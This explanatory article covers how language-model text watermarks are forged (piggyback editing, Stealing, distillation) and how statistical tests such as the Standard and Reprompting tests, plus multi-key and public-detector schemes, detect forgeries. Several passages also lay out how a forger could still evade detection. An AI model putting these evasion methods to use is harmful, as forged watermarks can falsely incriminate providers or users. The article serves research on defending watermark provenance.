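# Detecting forged language-model watermarks from the traces that forgery leaves

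## How text watermarks work and how they are forged

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a language model's provider builds into the model's output so that it can recognise the text later. Readers do not notice the pattern, but a program with the right secret number can find it in a passage of a few dozen words. Google's Gemini app and Anthropic's Claude models produce watermarked text.

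Suppose a harmful text, such as a libel, appears online and a model provider's detector finds the provider's watermark in it. The provider has to decide whether its model wrote the text. If it did, a safeguard failed and needs repair. Otherwise, somebody forged the watermark, and the provider may be blamed for text its model didn't write. Some watermarks also encode which customer requested the text, so a forgery could incriminate a particular user, as Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) point out in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*.

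The watermark detector alone cannot distinguish a forged watermark from a genuine one. In *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks*, Thibaud Gloaguen, Nikola Jovanović, Robin Staab and Martin Vechev of ETH Zurich proposed the first statistical tests that can help. ("Spoofing" is the field's word for forgery.) The tests rely on a trace that forgers leave in the forged text when they learn the watermark from samples. The researchers first circulated the paper in October 2024 as "Discovering Clues of Spoofed LM Watermarks". They presented it under its current title at an ICLR 2025 workshop on watermarking, published it in the proceedings of ICML 2025, and made their code public.

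### The Red-Green watermark and its detector

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, one at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, typically 50,000 tokens or more, converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token accordingly. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, placed a watermark between the scoring and the drawing. Their design, the Red-Green watermark, works as follows in the version with a private key:

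1. The provider's software takes the h tokens just before the current position. These tokens are the context, and h is the context size.
2. It combines the context with the private key, a secret number, to seed a pseudorandom number generator. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share γ of all tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest. The same key and the same context always give the same split.
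3. It adds a constant δ to the score of every green token and leaves the red scores alone.
4. The model draws the next token from the adjusted probabilities.

Adding δ to a green token's score multiplies its odds against a red token by e^δ, which is about 7.4 when δ = 2. If the model would otherwise choose equally between a green word and a red one, it then picks the green word 88% of the time. The watermark has little effect where only one word fits. If the model gives "Obama" a probability of 99.9% after "Barack", "Obama" still appears more than 99% of the time even when it is red. The watermark is therefore stronger in passages where the model has a real choice of words, and weak in computer code or memorised text.

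Detection requires the key but not the model. The provider's software goes through a text, rebuilds the green list at each position and records whether the token there is green or red. This record is the text's colour sequence. Somebody who writes without any knowledge of the green lists will hit green with a share γ of their tokens on average. To measure the excess over that share, the watermark detector computes

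$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\,\gamma\,(1-\gamma)}}$$

where G is the number of green tokens and T the number of tokens scored. The denominator is the standard deviation of the green count under pure chance, so z gives the excess in standard deviations. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when z is above 4, a value that unmarked text exceeds about 3 times in 100,000.

When γ = 0.25, a text of 400 tokens contains 100 green tokens on average by chance, with a standard deviation of √75, or 8.66. The detection threshold is four standard deviations, or 34.6 tokens, above this average, so the detector flags a text with at least 135 green tokens. A text with 160 green tokens, 40% of the total, has a z of 6.9.

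Much shorter texts can be enough. One example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues has 36 tokens, of which 28 are green, compared with 9 expected by chance. Without the watermark, the probability of such a count is about 6 in 100 trillion. They also tested about 500 texts of 200 tokens each, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. The average text had about 160 green tokens, compared with 100 expected by chance, and the detector caught 98.4% of the texts. In most of the texts it missed, the model had little choice of words, typically because it was repeating something from its training data.

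Repeated phrases can cause the detector to flag human writing. If the key happens to make "Obama" green after "Barack", an article that uses the full name fifty times gets fifty green tokens from one chance assignment. Kirchenbauer and colleagues prefer to count each n-gram (here the context plus the current token) only the first time it occurs, so T is smaller than the text's full length when n-grams repeat.

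The z-score tests the hypothesis that the writer knew nothing of the green lists. A z of 6.9 is enough to reject it, since chance alone would produce such a value only about twice in a trillion texts. Whoever wrote the text, or the material it came from, must therefore have had some information about which tokens are green. The private key is only one source of such information, so a high z does not show that the provider's model wrote the text.

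### Three kinds of forgery

The easiest forgery starts with a genuine text, meaning one generated with the private key, and changes a few words. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) describes this piggyback attack, which Pang and colleagues introduced in 2024. The attacker reverses the meaning of a passage or inserts hate speech, and the watermark remains detectable because few tokens change colour. With a context size of 1, changing a token can affect only its own colour and that of the next token, so changing five tokens in the 400-token text above affects at most ten colours. Even if all ten go from green to red, 150 green tokens remain and z is still 5.8.

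Piggybacking works because providers want watermarks to survive light editing. A watermark that didn't would be useless against anyone trying to hide their use of a model, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues designed theirs so that removing it requires changing a large fraction of the text. One defence ties the green lists to the meaning of the text, so that the watermark survives paraphrasing but not a reversal of meaning. Piggybacking is also limited because each forgery requires a new genuine watermarked text that is already close to what the attacker wants to publish.

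An attacker can escape that limit by composing a new text and querying the provider's model at every step to find out which tokens the watermark favours. This lets the attacker choose the content freely, but the cost of the queries grows with every token, and the provider can withdraw access.

In learning-based forgery, the attacker first collects a large body of genuine watermarked text and infers from it how the watermark behaves. The attacker can then write forgeries without using the provider's model. Gloaguen and colleagues judge this the most practical kind of forgery because, after learning the watermark once, the attacker can produce any number of texts on any subject. Their tests address two such attacks.

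Stealing, the attack of Jovanović and colleagues, estimates the green lists from token counts. A token that follows a certain context unusually often in genuine watermarked text is probably green there, and the attacker's own language model then favors tokens that look green. In distillation, the attacker fine-tunes a model on genuine text, and the model learns the watermark without any explicit estimate of the lists. In an experiment in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), a 1.4-billion-parameter model learned a watermark from the output of a 7-billion-parameter model, although the two models divide text into tokens differently. The learned watermark was weaker than the original but still easy to detect, at least for watermarks that strongly shift the model's word choices.

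Either way, the attacker works from a sample that covers only a small part of what there is to learn. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context size of 1, the key defines 50,000 green lists. With a context size of 3, there are up to 125 trillion contexts, and a forger must guess or generalise the green lists for nearly all of them.

Jovanović and colleagues describe the choice of context length, h, as a trade-off between resistance to forgery and resistance to removal. A longer context makes forgery harder, but each token then influences the colours of more of its successors, so an editor can remove the mark by changing fewer words. At the other extreme, the scheme called Unigram sets h to 0 and uses a single green list throughout, which resists removal well but gives a forger only one list to learn.

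In 2024, Jovanović and colleagues used Stealing to forge watermarks for a one-time query cost below $50, at the prices OpenAI then charged for access to ChatGPT. More than 80% of the forged texts both passed the detector and were of good quality, even when the watermark was a Red-Green variant with a context size of 3, which earlier researchers had considered safe.

The figure does not carry over to every watermark. In December of that year Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (2024), in *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, turned the same attack on SynthID-Text, the watermark in Gemini, and succeeded 4% of the time. They traced the drop by adding SynthID-Text's components one after another to a Red-Green scheme with a context size of 3:

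| Scheme | Success rate of Stealing |
|---|---|
| Red-Green, context size 3 | 82% |
| with a longer context | 15% |
| with SynthID-Text's sampling method as well | 9% |
| with the watermark also switched off for repeated contexts (full SynthID-Text) | 4% |
| full SynthID-Text, attacker with three times the queries | 15% |

Most of the protection came from the longer context. As the trade-off predicts, the longer context also made the watermark easier to remove, and ordinary paraphrasing software with no knowledge of the watermark removed it from more than 90% of texts. The last row also suggests that part of the protection depends on the attacker's budget. The attack was not designed for SynthID-Text, so an adapted attack might do better than 4%.

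*DITTO* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) later forged watermarks by distillation and called for techniques that can tell authentic marks from expert imitations. Attackers with more access achieve the highest acceptance rates. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks under common conditions. In its trials on Red-Green watermarks, one forger got 98–100% of its texts past the detector, but only 47–64% when an automatic grader also had to find the text acceptable. That forger needs live queries to the provider's model and the scores that the model assigns to its tokens. Stealing needs neither once the attacker has a collection of genuine text.

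### Genuine or forged, as a hypothesis test

Gloaguen and colleagues treat the provider's problem as a second statistical test, run on texts that have already passed the watermark detector. The null hypothesis is that the text is genuine, meaning someone generated it with the private key. The alternative is that someone without the key forged it after learning to imitate the watermark from samples.

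Testing for forgery is different from detecting a watermark, and its errors have different consequences. A watermark detector produces a false positive when it attributes human text to the model. In a forgery test, a false positive is a genuine text classified as forged, which leads the provider to disown something its model wrote and perhaps leave a faulty safeguard in place. Because the null hypothesis is that the text is genuine, the provider can set the rate of this error in advance, for example at 1 in 100. The test's power, which is the share of forged texts it catches, depends on the attack and the amount of text, so the provider cannot set it in advance. Failure to reject a text means that the evidence of forgery was too weak at the chosen error rate, not that the text is proven genuine.

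The provider runs the test. It holds the private key, so it can compute the colour sequence of any text. It can also use its model to generate new genuine text for comparison. Outsiders have neither the key nor the model unless the provider shares them.

The provider may examine a single document or several texts from one source, such as the posts of one account. Pooling texts gives a longer colour sequence and so more evidence. This is valid only if the texts are all genuine or all forged, since a mixture fits neither hypothesis.

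Jovanović and colleagues follow the usual rule in security research and assume that the attacker knows the scheme and all its settings, including h, γ and δ, but not the key. Gloaguen and colleagues exclude the case of a leaked key. An attacker with the key could bias a model's word choices exactly as the provider does, and the resulting text would count as genuine under the null hypothesis. Piggyback forgeries also lie outside the alternative hypothesis. Nearly all of such a text did come from the provider's model, so a finding of "genuine" does not rule out that someone changed a few words afterwards.

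## Why forged text carries a trace, and how two tests measure it

An attacker who learns a watermark from samples knows some of the green lists much better than others. For n-grams that occur in the collected text, the attacker can work out which tokens are green and favour them. For other n-grams, colour doesn't affect which tokens the attacker's model generates, so about a fraction γ of them are green by chance. Gloaguen and colleagues base both of their tests on this unevenness. Common n-grams are most likely to be in the attacker's sample, so a token in a forged text is more likely to be green if its n-gram is common. The provider has no such gaps in knowledge, because the private key gives the green list for every context.

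### What a forger can learn from a sample

Suppose a model without a watermark would write a certain token 5% of the time after a certain context, with the remaining probability spread over many other tokens. With γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, the watermark raises the 5% to about 13% if the token is green and lowers it to about 2% if it is red. If the attacker's sample contains the context 200 times, the token will follow it about 26 times if it is green and about 4 times if it is red, so the attacker can easily tell its colour. If the sample contains the context only twice, the token will most likely not follow it either time, whatever its colour, and the attacker learns almost nothing.

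Distillation has the same limitation as Stealing, since the attacker's model gets few examples of a rare context.

In a simplified example, a genuine text and a forged one are each 400 tokens long, under a watermark with γ = 0.25. In both, half of the n-grams are common in ordinary writing and half are rare.

| Text | Green tokens among 200 common n-grams | Green tokens among 200 rare n-grams | Total green |
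|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Forged | 110 | 50 | 160 |

The watermark detector counts only the total number of green tokens, so both texts get the same z-score of 6.9. In the genuine text, 40% of the tokens are green for both rare and common n-grams. In the forged text, 25% are green for the rare n-grams, which is no better than chance, and 55% for the common ones.

A correlation coefficient puts a number on the difference. Give each token a 1 if it is green and a 0 if it is red, and give its n-gram a 1 if it is common and a 0 if it is rare. In the genuine text the correlation between colour and frequency is 0. In the forged text it is

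$$\frac{110 \cdot 150 - 90 \cdot 50}{\sqrt{160 \cdot 240 \cdot 200 \cdot 200}} \approx 0.31$$

Multiplying by 20, the square root of the number of tokens, gives about 6.1. If colour and frequency were unrelated, this product would roughly follow a standard normal distribution, and a value this far from zero would occur in about one in a billion texts.

Real traces are much weaker than this. N-grams don't divide neatly into those the attacker knows and those the attacker doesn't, and an attacker can sometimes generalise from one context to a similar one. The provider also doesn't have the attacker's sample and can only guess its contents from general word frequencies.

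### Predictable words in genuine text

The example so far assumes that colour and frequency are unrelated in genuine text. The key does assign colours without regard to frequency, but the watermark influences the model's choice more in some places than in others, and this variation is related to frequency.

When only one continuation is plausible, as with "Obama" after "Barack", the model writes it whatever its colour, so such tokens are green only about as often as chance predicts. They also tend to complete common n-grams, because other writers had little choice either. When many continuations are plausible, the watermark leads the model to write more green tokens, but each n-gram is rarer. Genuine text therefore has relatively few green tokens among its common n-grams, and the correlation between colour and n-gram frequency is negative, as Gloaguen and colleagues show in an appendix.

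In the stylised example, the genuine text might have 70 green tokens among the common n-grams and 90 among the rare ones. The total is still 160, but the correlation is −0.10. In a text of 1,000 tokens with the same proportions, the correlation times √1000 is −3.2. A provider who expected zero would take this as strong evidence that something was wrong with the text, even though it is genuine.

The same effect can hide a forgery. Places where only one word fits also lower the correlation in the attacker's text, while the attacker's uneven knowledge of the green lists raises it. If the two effects cancel, the correlation is near zero and the forged text looks genuine to anyone who takes zero as the standard. The Standard test avoids this problem by replacing n-gram frequency with a score that is unrelated to colour in genuine text, and the Reprompting test does so by measuring what correlation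 a genuine text of the same sort would have.

### The statistic and its distribution

Both tests use the same statistic. Let x₁, …, x_T be the colour sequence of a text, with 1 for green and 0 for red, and let y₁, …, y_T be scores that the provider assigns to the same positions. The statistic S is the ordinary sample correlation between them:

$$S = \frac{\sum_t (x_t - \bar{x})(y_t - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (x_t - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum_t (y_t - \bar{y})^2}}$$

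where x̄ and ȳ are the averages over the text. S is positive when green tokens have higher scores on average than red tokens.

To turn S into a test, the provider needs to know how far S can be from zero by chance. Gloaguen and colleagues prove that if the colours and the scores are independent, then under some technical conditions the distribution of √T · S approaches a standard normal distribution as the text gets longer.

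The argument is easiest to follow in a simple case, where each colour is drawn independently, with the same probability p of being green, and no single score accounts for much of the variation among the scores.

1. Hold the scores fixed. Because the colours are independent of them, this does not change how the colours behave.
2. The deviations of the scores from their average add up to zero, so replacing x̄ by p leaves the numerator of S unchanged. The numerator is now a sum of independent terms, each with mean zero. By the central limit theorem it is approximately normal, with variance p(1 − p) · Σ(y_t − ȳ)².
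3. In a long text, Σ(x_t − x̄)² is close to T · p(1 − p). Dividing the numerator by the denominator therefore cancels both p and the scores, and leaves an approximately normal quantity with variance 1/T.
4. Multiplying by √T gives a variance of 1. Since nothing in this result depends on which scores were held fixed, it also holds when they vary.

Because of this cancellation, the provider does not need to know how strongly the watermark affected a particular text, or what share of its tokens should be green.

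Besides independence between the colours and the scores, the test needs some condition on how neighbouring tokens relate to each other. If both sequences came in long runs, a few runs could line up by accident and produce a large correlation, and 1,000 tokens would contain much less evidence than 1,000 independent draws. In real text, predictable passages have fewer green tokens than open-ended ones, so the normal distribution is only an approximation.

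The lemma also implies that detection depends heavily on text length. At a false positive rate of 1%, the provider rejects a text when √T · S is above 2.58 or below −2.58. A correlation of 0.31 reaches that threshold with about 70 tokens. If the true correlation is 0.05, the provider needs about 2,650 tokens for an even chance of catching the forgery.

### The Standard test

In the Standard test, the score at each position is the frequency of the token h places back, which is the earliest token in the context.

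Suppose the context size is 3 and each word in the phrase "of the United States" is one token. When the provider scores "States", the context is "of the United" and the token three places back is "of". "States" is easy to predict because it follows "United", and the frequency of "of" has little to do with that. The score is therefore roughly unrelated to how predictable the current token is, and so to how much the watermark could affect it. But the score is still somewhat related to what the attacker knows, because a context is more likely to occur in the attacker's sample if it begins with a common token.

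The provider computes the colour sequence with the private key, assigns the scores, and calculates Z = √T · S. If the text is genuine and the independence assumption holds, Z is approximately standard normal. A text of 2,500 tokens with S = 0.06 gives Z = 3.0 and a p-value of about 0.003, so the provider would call it forged at a false positive rate of 1%. The same correlation in a text of 400 tokens gives Z = 1.2, which is too low to call the text forged at that rate.

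Gloaguen and colleagues make the test two-sided, so a large deviation in either direction counts as evidence of forgery. The attacker's uneven knowledge should push the correlation upwards, so a one-sided test would also make sense and would halve the p-value for a positive Z. The two-sided test has slightly less power but doesn't depend on predicting the direction correctly.

The test takes little compute because the provider does not have to run its language model, but the score is weak. The provider can infer very little from a context beginning with "of" about whether the attacker ever saw the whole of "of the United States", so much of the trace is lost. The independence assumption is also harder to defend for short contexts. With a context size of 1, the token h places back is the one immediately before the current token. In the example, that token is "United", the word that makes "States"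 predictable.

### The Reprompting test

The Reprompting test uses the more informative score, the frequency of the whole (h+1)-gram. The provider cannot count n-grams in the attacker's sample, so it counts them in a public corpus, assuming that most n-grams common in one large body of text are also common in another.

For the reasons given above, this score is related to colour even in genuine text, so S has a mean μ, usually negative, and a variance of about 1/T. (The paper's equation for this distribution is loosely written, but this is the reading that agrees with the lemma.) The provider cannot measure μ once and reuse it, because μ depends on the kind of text. For example, a legal notice full of stock phrases has many more forced words than a short story.

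So the provider produces a genuine text to compare with. It gives its own model the first 25 tokens of the received text as a prompt and lets the model continue with the watermark switched on. The continuation is genuine by construction, even if the prompt came from a forgery, and it should resemble the received text in subject and style. The provider then computes S for both and divides the difference by its standard deviation:

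$$Z = \frac{S_{\text{received}} - S_{\text{new}}}{\sqrt{1/T + 1/T'}}$$

where T and T′ are the lengths of the two texts. If the received text is genuine, both correlations have about the same mean, which drops out of the difference, and Z is approximately standard normal.

Suppose the received text has a correlation of 0.05 and the new continuation has −0.10, with 1,000 tokens each. The difference is 0.15, with a standard deviation of √(2/1000), or about 0.045, so Z is about 3.4 and the two-sided p-value is about 0.001. If the provider had compared the 0.05 with zero instead, Z would have been 1.6 and the p-value 0.11, and it would have missed the forgery.

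The comparison adds noise because the continuation is also a finite sample. When the two texts are equally long, the variance of the difference is twice that of a single correlation. The provider can reduce this variance by generating more text. With 10,000 tokens of new text instead of 1,000, and the same two correlations, Z would rise from 3.4 to 4.5. More text does not help if the continuation is a poor match. The customer who requested a genuine text may have used detailed instructions that the provider does not see in the first 25 tokens, and the model may write quite differently without them. The test assumes that such differences have little effect on μ.

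### Refinements

Among other changes to this basic procedure, Gloaguen and colleagues drop repeated n-grams, as careful watermark detectors do, because the repeats add no new evidence.

They also replace n-gram frequencies by their ranks. A few n-grams, such as "of the", are so much more common than the rest that they would dominate a plain correlation. In an extreme case, a text has 1,000 tokens, 400 of them green, and one n-gram is so frequent that all the other frequencies are negligible. S would then be about 0.04 if that one token were green and −0.03 if it were red, regardless of the other 999. With ranks, the most common n-gram is only one place above the next. This makes the statistic Spearman's rank correlation; ranking the colours as well would make no difference, since they take only two values. De Winter, Gosling and Potter (2016), in *Comparing the Pearson and Spearman correlation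 coefficients across distributions and sample sizes*, recommend Spearman's correlation for data with heavy tails or outliers, and found that it can reduce the variability of the estimate by about 20%.

A correlation can't go beyond −1 or 1, so its distribution becomes lopsided near those limits and its variance depends on its true value. The standard remedy is the Fisher transformation,

$$F(S) = \tfrac{1}{2} \ln \frac{1+S}{1-S}$$

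which makes the distribution closer to normal and keeps the variance nearly constant. At the small correlations that matter here it hardly changes the value: 0.10 becomes 0.1003. For a transformed rank correlation, Gloaguen and colleagues use a variance of 1.06/(T − 3) in place of 1/T.

Their paper calls the square root of that expression the "variance", but it is the standard deviation. *An introduction to new robust linear and monotonic correlation coefficients* has a closely related formula, with (1 + 0.5r²)/(n − 3) as the variance of a transformed correlation r from n observations and the square root as its standard error. In the Reprompting example, the transformation and the corrected variance together change Z from 3.4 to 3.3, and the p-value is still about 0.001. An implementer who took their wording literally and used the square root as the variance would get a Z of 0.6 and miss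 the forgery.

Finally, the provider can join several texts from one source into a single long sequence. For example, a 500-token post with a correlation of 0.05 gives a Z of about 1.1, but ten such posts joined together give a Z of 3.5, with a p-value of about 0.0004.

Joining texts can cause a false alarm even when all of them are genuine. Suppose one text of 2,500 tokens has 50% green tokens and 60% common n-grams, and another of the same length has 30% and 40%. Even if colour and frequency are unrelated within each text, the joined sequence has a correlation of 0.04, because the greener text also has more common n-grams. Over 5,000 tokens that gives a Z of 2.9, enough for a false alarm at the 1% level. The Reprompting test offers some protection, since the provider can generate a continuation for each text and join those too. The continuations then differ from one another in much the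 same way as the received texts, so most of the spurious correlation appears on both sides of the comparison.

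## What the tests settle about watermark reliability, and what they do not

Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that a forger has to do more than fool the watermark detector to imitate genuine text, so current attacks are less effective than researchers had thought. The size of the difference depends on the length of the text. Jovanović and colleagues succeeded more than 80% of the time with Stealing at a context size of 3. At that context size and a false positive rate of 1%, the Reprompting test catches 47% of forged 500-token texts and 99% of forged 2,000-token texts. If it catches good and bad forgeries equally often, the forger's success rate falls from 80% to about 42% for the shorter texts and about 1% for the longer ones.

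Only the provider can run this second test, since anyone given the private key to check the result could also use it to forge. A newspaper or a court therefore has to trust the provider, which benefits from a finding of forgery. The result of the Reprompting test also depends on a randomly generated continuation, so a provider could generate several and report only the most favourable comparison, which would raise the false positive rate above the stated one. Fixing the procedure in advance would prevent this, but outsiders would still need an auditor with access to the key to confirm that the provider had followed it.

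### From a test result to a verdict on one text

How often a forgery test is right when it labels a text forged depends on how common forgery is, as well as on the test's error rates. Suppose the watermark detector flags 10,000 texts, of which 100 are forged. At a false positive rate of 1%, the forgery test wrongly labels 99 of the 9,900 genuine texts as forged. With a power of 91%, the lowest that Gloaguen and colleagues measured at 3,000 tokens, it also detects 91 of the forged texts, so 48% of its forgery labels are correct. With a power of 16%, their lowest figure at 500 tokens, it detects only 16, and 14% of its forgery labels are correct.

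| Forged share of flagged texts | Power | Accusations that are right | Forged share of texts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 48% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 16% | 14% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 91% | 99% | 8% |
| 50% | 16% | 94% | 46% |

Passing the forgery test does not prove that a text is genuine, as the last column shows. If the provider initially thought forgery and genuine output equally likely, a pass on a short text lowers the probability of forgery only from 50% to 46%.

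The 1% rows describe routine screening, where nearly all flagged texts are genuine. A provider that screens on this scale should choose a stricter threshold. In one experiment with Distillation, the Reprompting test detected 94% of forged texts of 1,000 tokens at a false positive rate of 0.1%. On the same 10,000 texts, those rates would result in about 10 false accusations and 94 correct ones. With a single disputed text, by contrast, the provider may already have reasons to suspect forgery, for example if its model reliably refuses to write that kind of text.

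A rejection indicates that the text was probably not written with the provider's key, but even a correct one doesn't prove that anybody was trying to incriminate the provider. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, point out that a detected watermark may come from direct generation, from deliberate forgery, or from a model that inherited it through distillation. A company that trains its own model on another provider's output may only want a better model, but it is doing what the Distillation attacker does, so its model's text should carry the same trace.

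Tamim and Khan also assess watermarks against the criteria that US federal courts use for scientific evidence, one of which is a known error rate. The forgery tests only partly meet this criterion. The provider sets the false positive rate, but the tests' power depends on the forger's method, which nobody else is likely to know in a real dispute.

### What a forger can still do

A forger's simplest precaution is to keep each text short. A libellous post may have only 200 tokens, and the provider can pool several posts only if it knows that they come from the same source. Gloaguen and colleagues made the long texts in their experiments by joining passages of 50 to 400 tokens, all by the same forger. If a forger spreads posts over many unconnected accounts, the provider will not know that they share a source.

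A forger could also try to avoid leaving the trace. The tests' power has no theoretical guarantee. Gloaguen and colleagues could only measure it on existing attacks, and they did not try newer ones such as DITTO. They suspect that a forger who learns the green lists adaptively might escape detection.

Two obvious ways for a forger to adapt do not seem to work well. One is to collect more data. When Gloaguen and colleagues gave the Distillation attacker nine times as much training text, the power in the experiment above fell only from 94% to 87%. The other is to imitate the watermark more weakly. The 400-token forged text in the earlier example had 160 green tokens, 110 of them among the common n-grams. It needs only 135 to pass the detector, so the forger could reduce the green tokens among the common n-grams from 110 to 85. But the correlation would still be about 0.19 and Z about 3.7, because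 all the excess green tokens would still come from n-grams the forger knows.

A more promising approach would be to choose queries to suit the text being forged. A forger who already knows what the text should say could ask the provider's model for passages that contain the rare contexts they need, and so fill the gaps in their knowledge that matter for that text. This would require more queries for each new text, and it gets harder as the context size grows.

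Another weakness of the Reprompting test is that the forger writes the 25 tokens that the provider uses as a prompt. Gloaguen and colleagues found that using these tokens instead of the original prompt reduced the test's power by at most 5 percentage points, but they limit this finding to forgers who do not try to exploit the substitution. A forger could open with a passage quite unlike the rest of the text, which would make the model's continuation a poor comparison.

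Some forgeries leave no trace. An attacker can learn Unigram's single green list completely, so Gloaguen and colleagues exclude the scheme. Piggyback editing escapes detection because the test tolerates some human edits to genuine text. In the team's trials, the false positive rate stayed at its set level even when human writing made up a fifth of an otherwise genuine text. This tolerance helps honest users, who often edit what a model writes, but the test cannot distinguish a harmless insertion from a malicious one.

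### Defences that change how text is generated

A provider could store everything its model writes and look up disputed texts. In *Mitigating Watermark Stealing Attacks in Generative Models via Multi-Key Watermarking*, Aremu, Hussein and colleagues (2025) object that this raises privacy concerns and requires a lot of storage. They propose randomised key selection instead, and test it further in a 2026 revision of the paper.

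The provider holds several private keys, and its software picks one at random for each response and uses it throughout. The detector later tries every key on a text and accepts the text as genuine only if exactly one key reveals a watermark. An attacker collects texts made with all the keys, and so learns to imitate a blend of their watermarks. If the imitation is strong, several keys tend to reveal a watermark, and if it is weak, none does.

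Suppose the attacker cannot tell which key produced which text. Each of the r keys then has the same probability a of showing up in a forgery, and if the keys show up independently of one another, the probability that exactly one does is

$$r\,a\,(1-a)^{r-1} \le \left(1-\frac{1}{r}\right)^{r-1}$$

The maximum occurs at a = 1/r and is 42% for four keys, however many texts the attacker has collected. Adding more keys lowers it further, but never below 37%. In the experiments with four keys, forgers did much worse than the 42% limit. The success rate of Stealing fell from 64–87% to 15–26%, and that of Distillation from 74–82% to 1–6%, where a success is a text that the detector accepts and that automatic graders judge harmful. In some trials with two keys, where the limit is 50%, forgers succeeded 53% or 56% of the time, so the assumptions behind the formula may hold only approximately.

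Much of the protection comes from insisting on exactly one key, as these results for one set of harmful requests show:

| Attack | One key | Four keys, at least one must show | Four keys, exactly one must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing | 75% | 50% | 26% |
| Distillation | 82% | 54% | 6% |

Using several keys has modest drawbacks. With four keys, the detector missed 3% of genuine texts, and paraphrasing removed the watermark about as often as before. A user who combines passages from several responses may produce a text with several keys, so Aremu and colleagues recommend reviewing such texts instead of making automatic accusations.

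The defence weakens if the attacker can sort the collected texts by key. Aremu and colleagues gave one attacker texts labelled with their keys. The attacker trained a classifier on them, used it to sort 10,000 new texts and learned from the largest group, which raised its success rate to 65%. Other attackers, without labels, grouped the texts by word frequency and reached 62% against Unigram and 45% against SelfHash, a Red-Green variant with a longer context. Their success against SelfHash was close to zero when they did not know the watermark's settings, but security researchers normally assume that attackers know them. Piggyback editing still works against this defence, because an edited response contains only one key.

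The Standard test for forgery takes little computation because it generates no text, and the Reprompting test needs the model only for texts under examination. In the first version of their paper, Aremu and colleagues dismissed statistical tests for forgery as computationally intensive and of limited effectiveness, but they describe the tests without running them. Their criticism of the tests' effectiveness is fair for short texts but much less so for long ones. The tests also need no change to the watermark, so unlike a new way of generating text, they work on text that a provider's model wrote years ago.

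In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, which Meta released in October 2026, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) look for a different way to keep the provider better informed than the forger. They ask whether a provider could let everybody use a watermark detector, even though a forger could then edit a text, check its score and repeat until it passed. In their design, the software picks one of two keys at random for each token, and the provider publishes a detector for only one key. A forger who works with the public detector raises the public score but leaves the score for the private key roughly unchanged.

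To measure the imbalance, the provider subtracts the private score from the public score at each token and adds up the differences. In untampered text the two keys are interchangeable, so each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The provider can therefore flip the signs at random 50,000 times and count how often the resulting total is at least as large as the real one.

The test caught most forgeries by attackers who ignored it, but fewer by those who took it into account. With access to a score for every token, these attackers could stop editing soon after the text passed. In one such setting, 99.9% of the forgeries passed the public detector, and 45% also passed the provider's private checks. When the public detector answered only yes or no, forgers did no better than chance.

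A forger who learns from genuine text does not need the public detector and picks up both keys equally, so there is no imbalance for this test to detect. In the trials of Milis and colleagues, such forgers succeeded with most texts at a context size of 2 but with no more than 3% at a context size of 3, so the longer context prevented nearly all of these forgeries. If a provider prefers a short context, the tests of Gloaguen and colleagues can be used to look for the forgeries that this test misses.

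Detecting piggyback editing requires a watermark that breaks when somebody changes the text. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that puts two signals into every token. One depends on the token just before it and survives editing. The other depends on the whole preceding text, so changing a word disrupts it from there on. A text with both signals counts as intact, and one with only the first counts as tampered. The method beat the best single-signal watermark in the paper's comparison by more than 66 percentage points at detecting tampering.

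The "tampered" category is broad, however. It includes text with a corrected typing error and a quotation that leaves out the opening. A learned forgery should also fall into this category, since an attacker can learn the first signal much more easily than the second. The provider would know that the text was not exactly what its model wrote, but would still have to find out why.

### Watermarks in use in late 2026

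*Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (Carmona, Irureta and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI has joined Google and Anthropic in watermarking text. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Claude models launched in the European Union since 2 August 2026 mark their output from the day they launch. Anthropic explained the method in August in "How Claude's text watermark works". OpenAI published a technical report on its scheme, textGrain, in October.

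When Gloaguen and colleagues wrote their paper, they could say that the only watermarks in prominent consumer models belonged to the Red-Green family, in which they included SynthID-Text. In *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes instead that SynthID builds on a method he proposed at OpenAI in 2022, and that Anthropic's scheme builds on SynthID. Carmona and colleagues also separate SynthID-Text from Red-Green watermarks, because it does not make any token more likely on average.

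Both classifications have some basis. SynthID-Text does use green and red lists, with a fresh pair in each of many rounds per token. When the green tokens in a round have a combined probability of 50%, a token's 10% probability becomes 15% if it is green and 5% if it is red. The average over all possible keys is still 10%, whereas the bonus in the original Red-Green watermark does not preserve the average. Milis and colleagues place textGrain among the schemes that also preserve it, so the old remark no longer describes the schemes in use.

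The forgery tests can in principle handle such schemes. Gloaguen and colleagues adapted the Reprompting test to Aaronson's method (AAR) and found higher power there than on Red-Green watermarks. But they did not test Google's SynthID-Text, and the versions that Anthropic and OpenAI use are not public. The published power figures therefore come from schemes that none of the three companies is known to use.

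It is also uncertain how much of a threat learned forgery poses to these companies. Carmona and colleagues, like Jovanović and colleagues before them, had little success against SynthID-Text. They tried three kinds of learning attack on the released version, with two language models. The detector accepted 5–9% of the forgeries, at a threshold where it would accept about 5% of ordinary text. However, their version of Stealing learned from only 5,000 to 12,000 texts, while Gloaguen and colleagues gave theirs 30,000. A larger collection might have worked better, as it did for Jovanović and colleagues. Tamim and Khan also cite a 2025 study by Yi and colleagues that extended forgery by distillation to SynthID-Text. Together, these results suggest that SynthID-Text is hard to forge with a modest budget, but they don't show that forging it is impossible.

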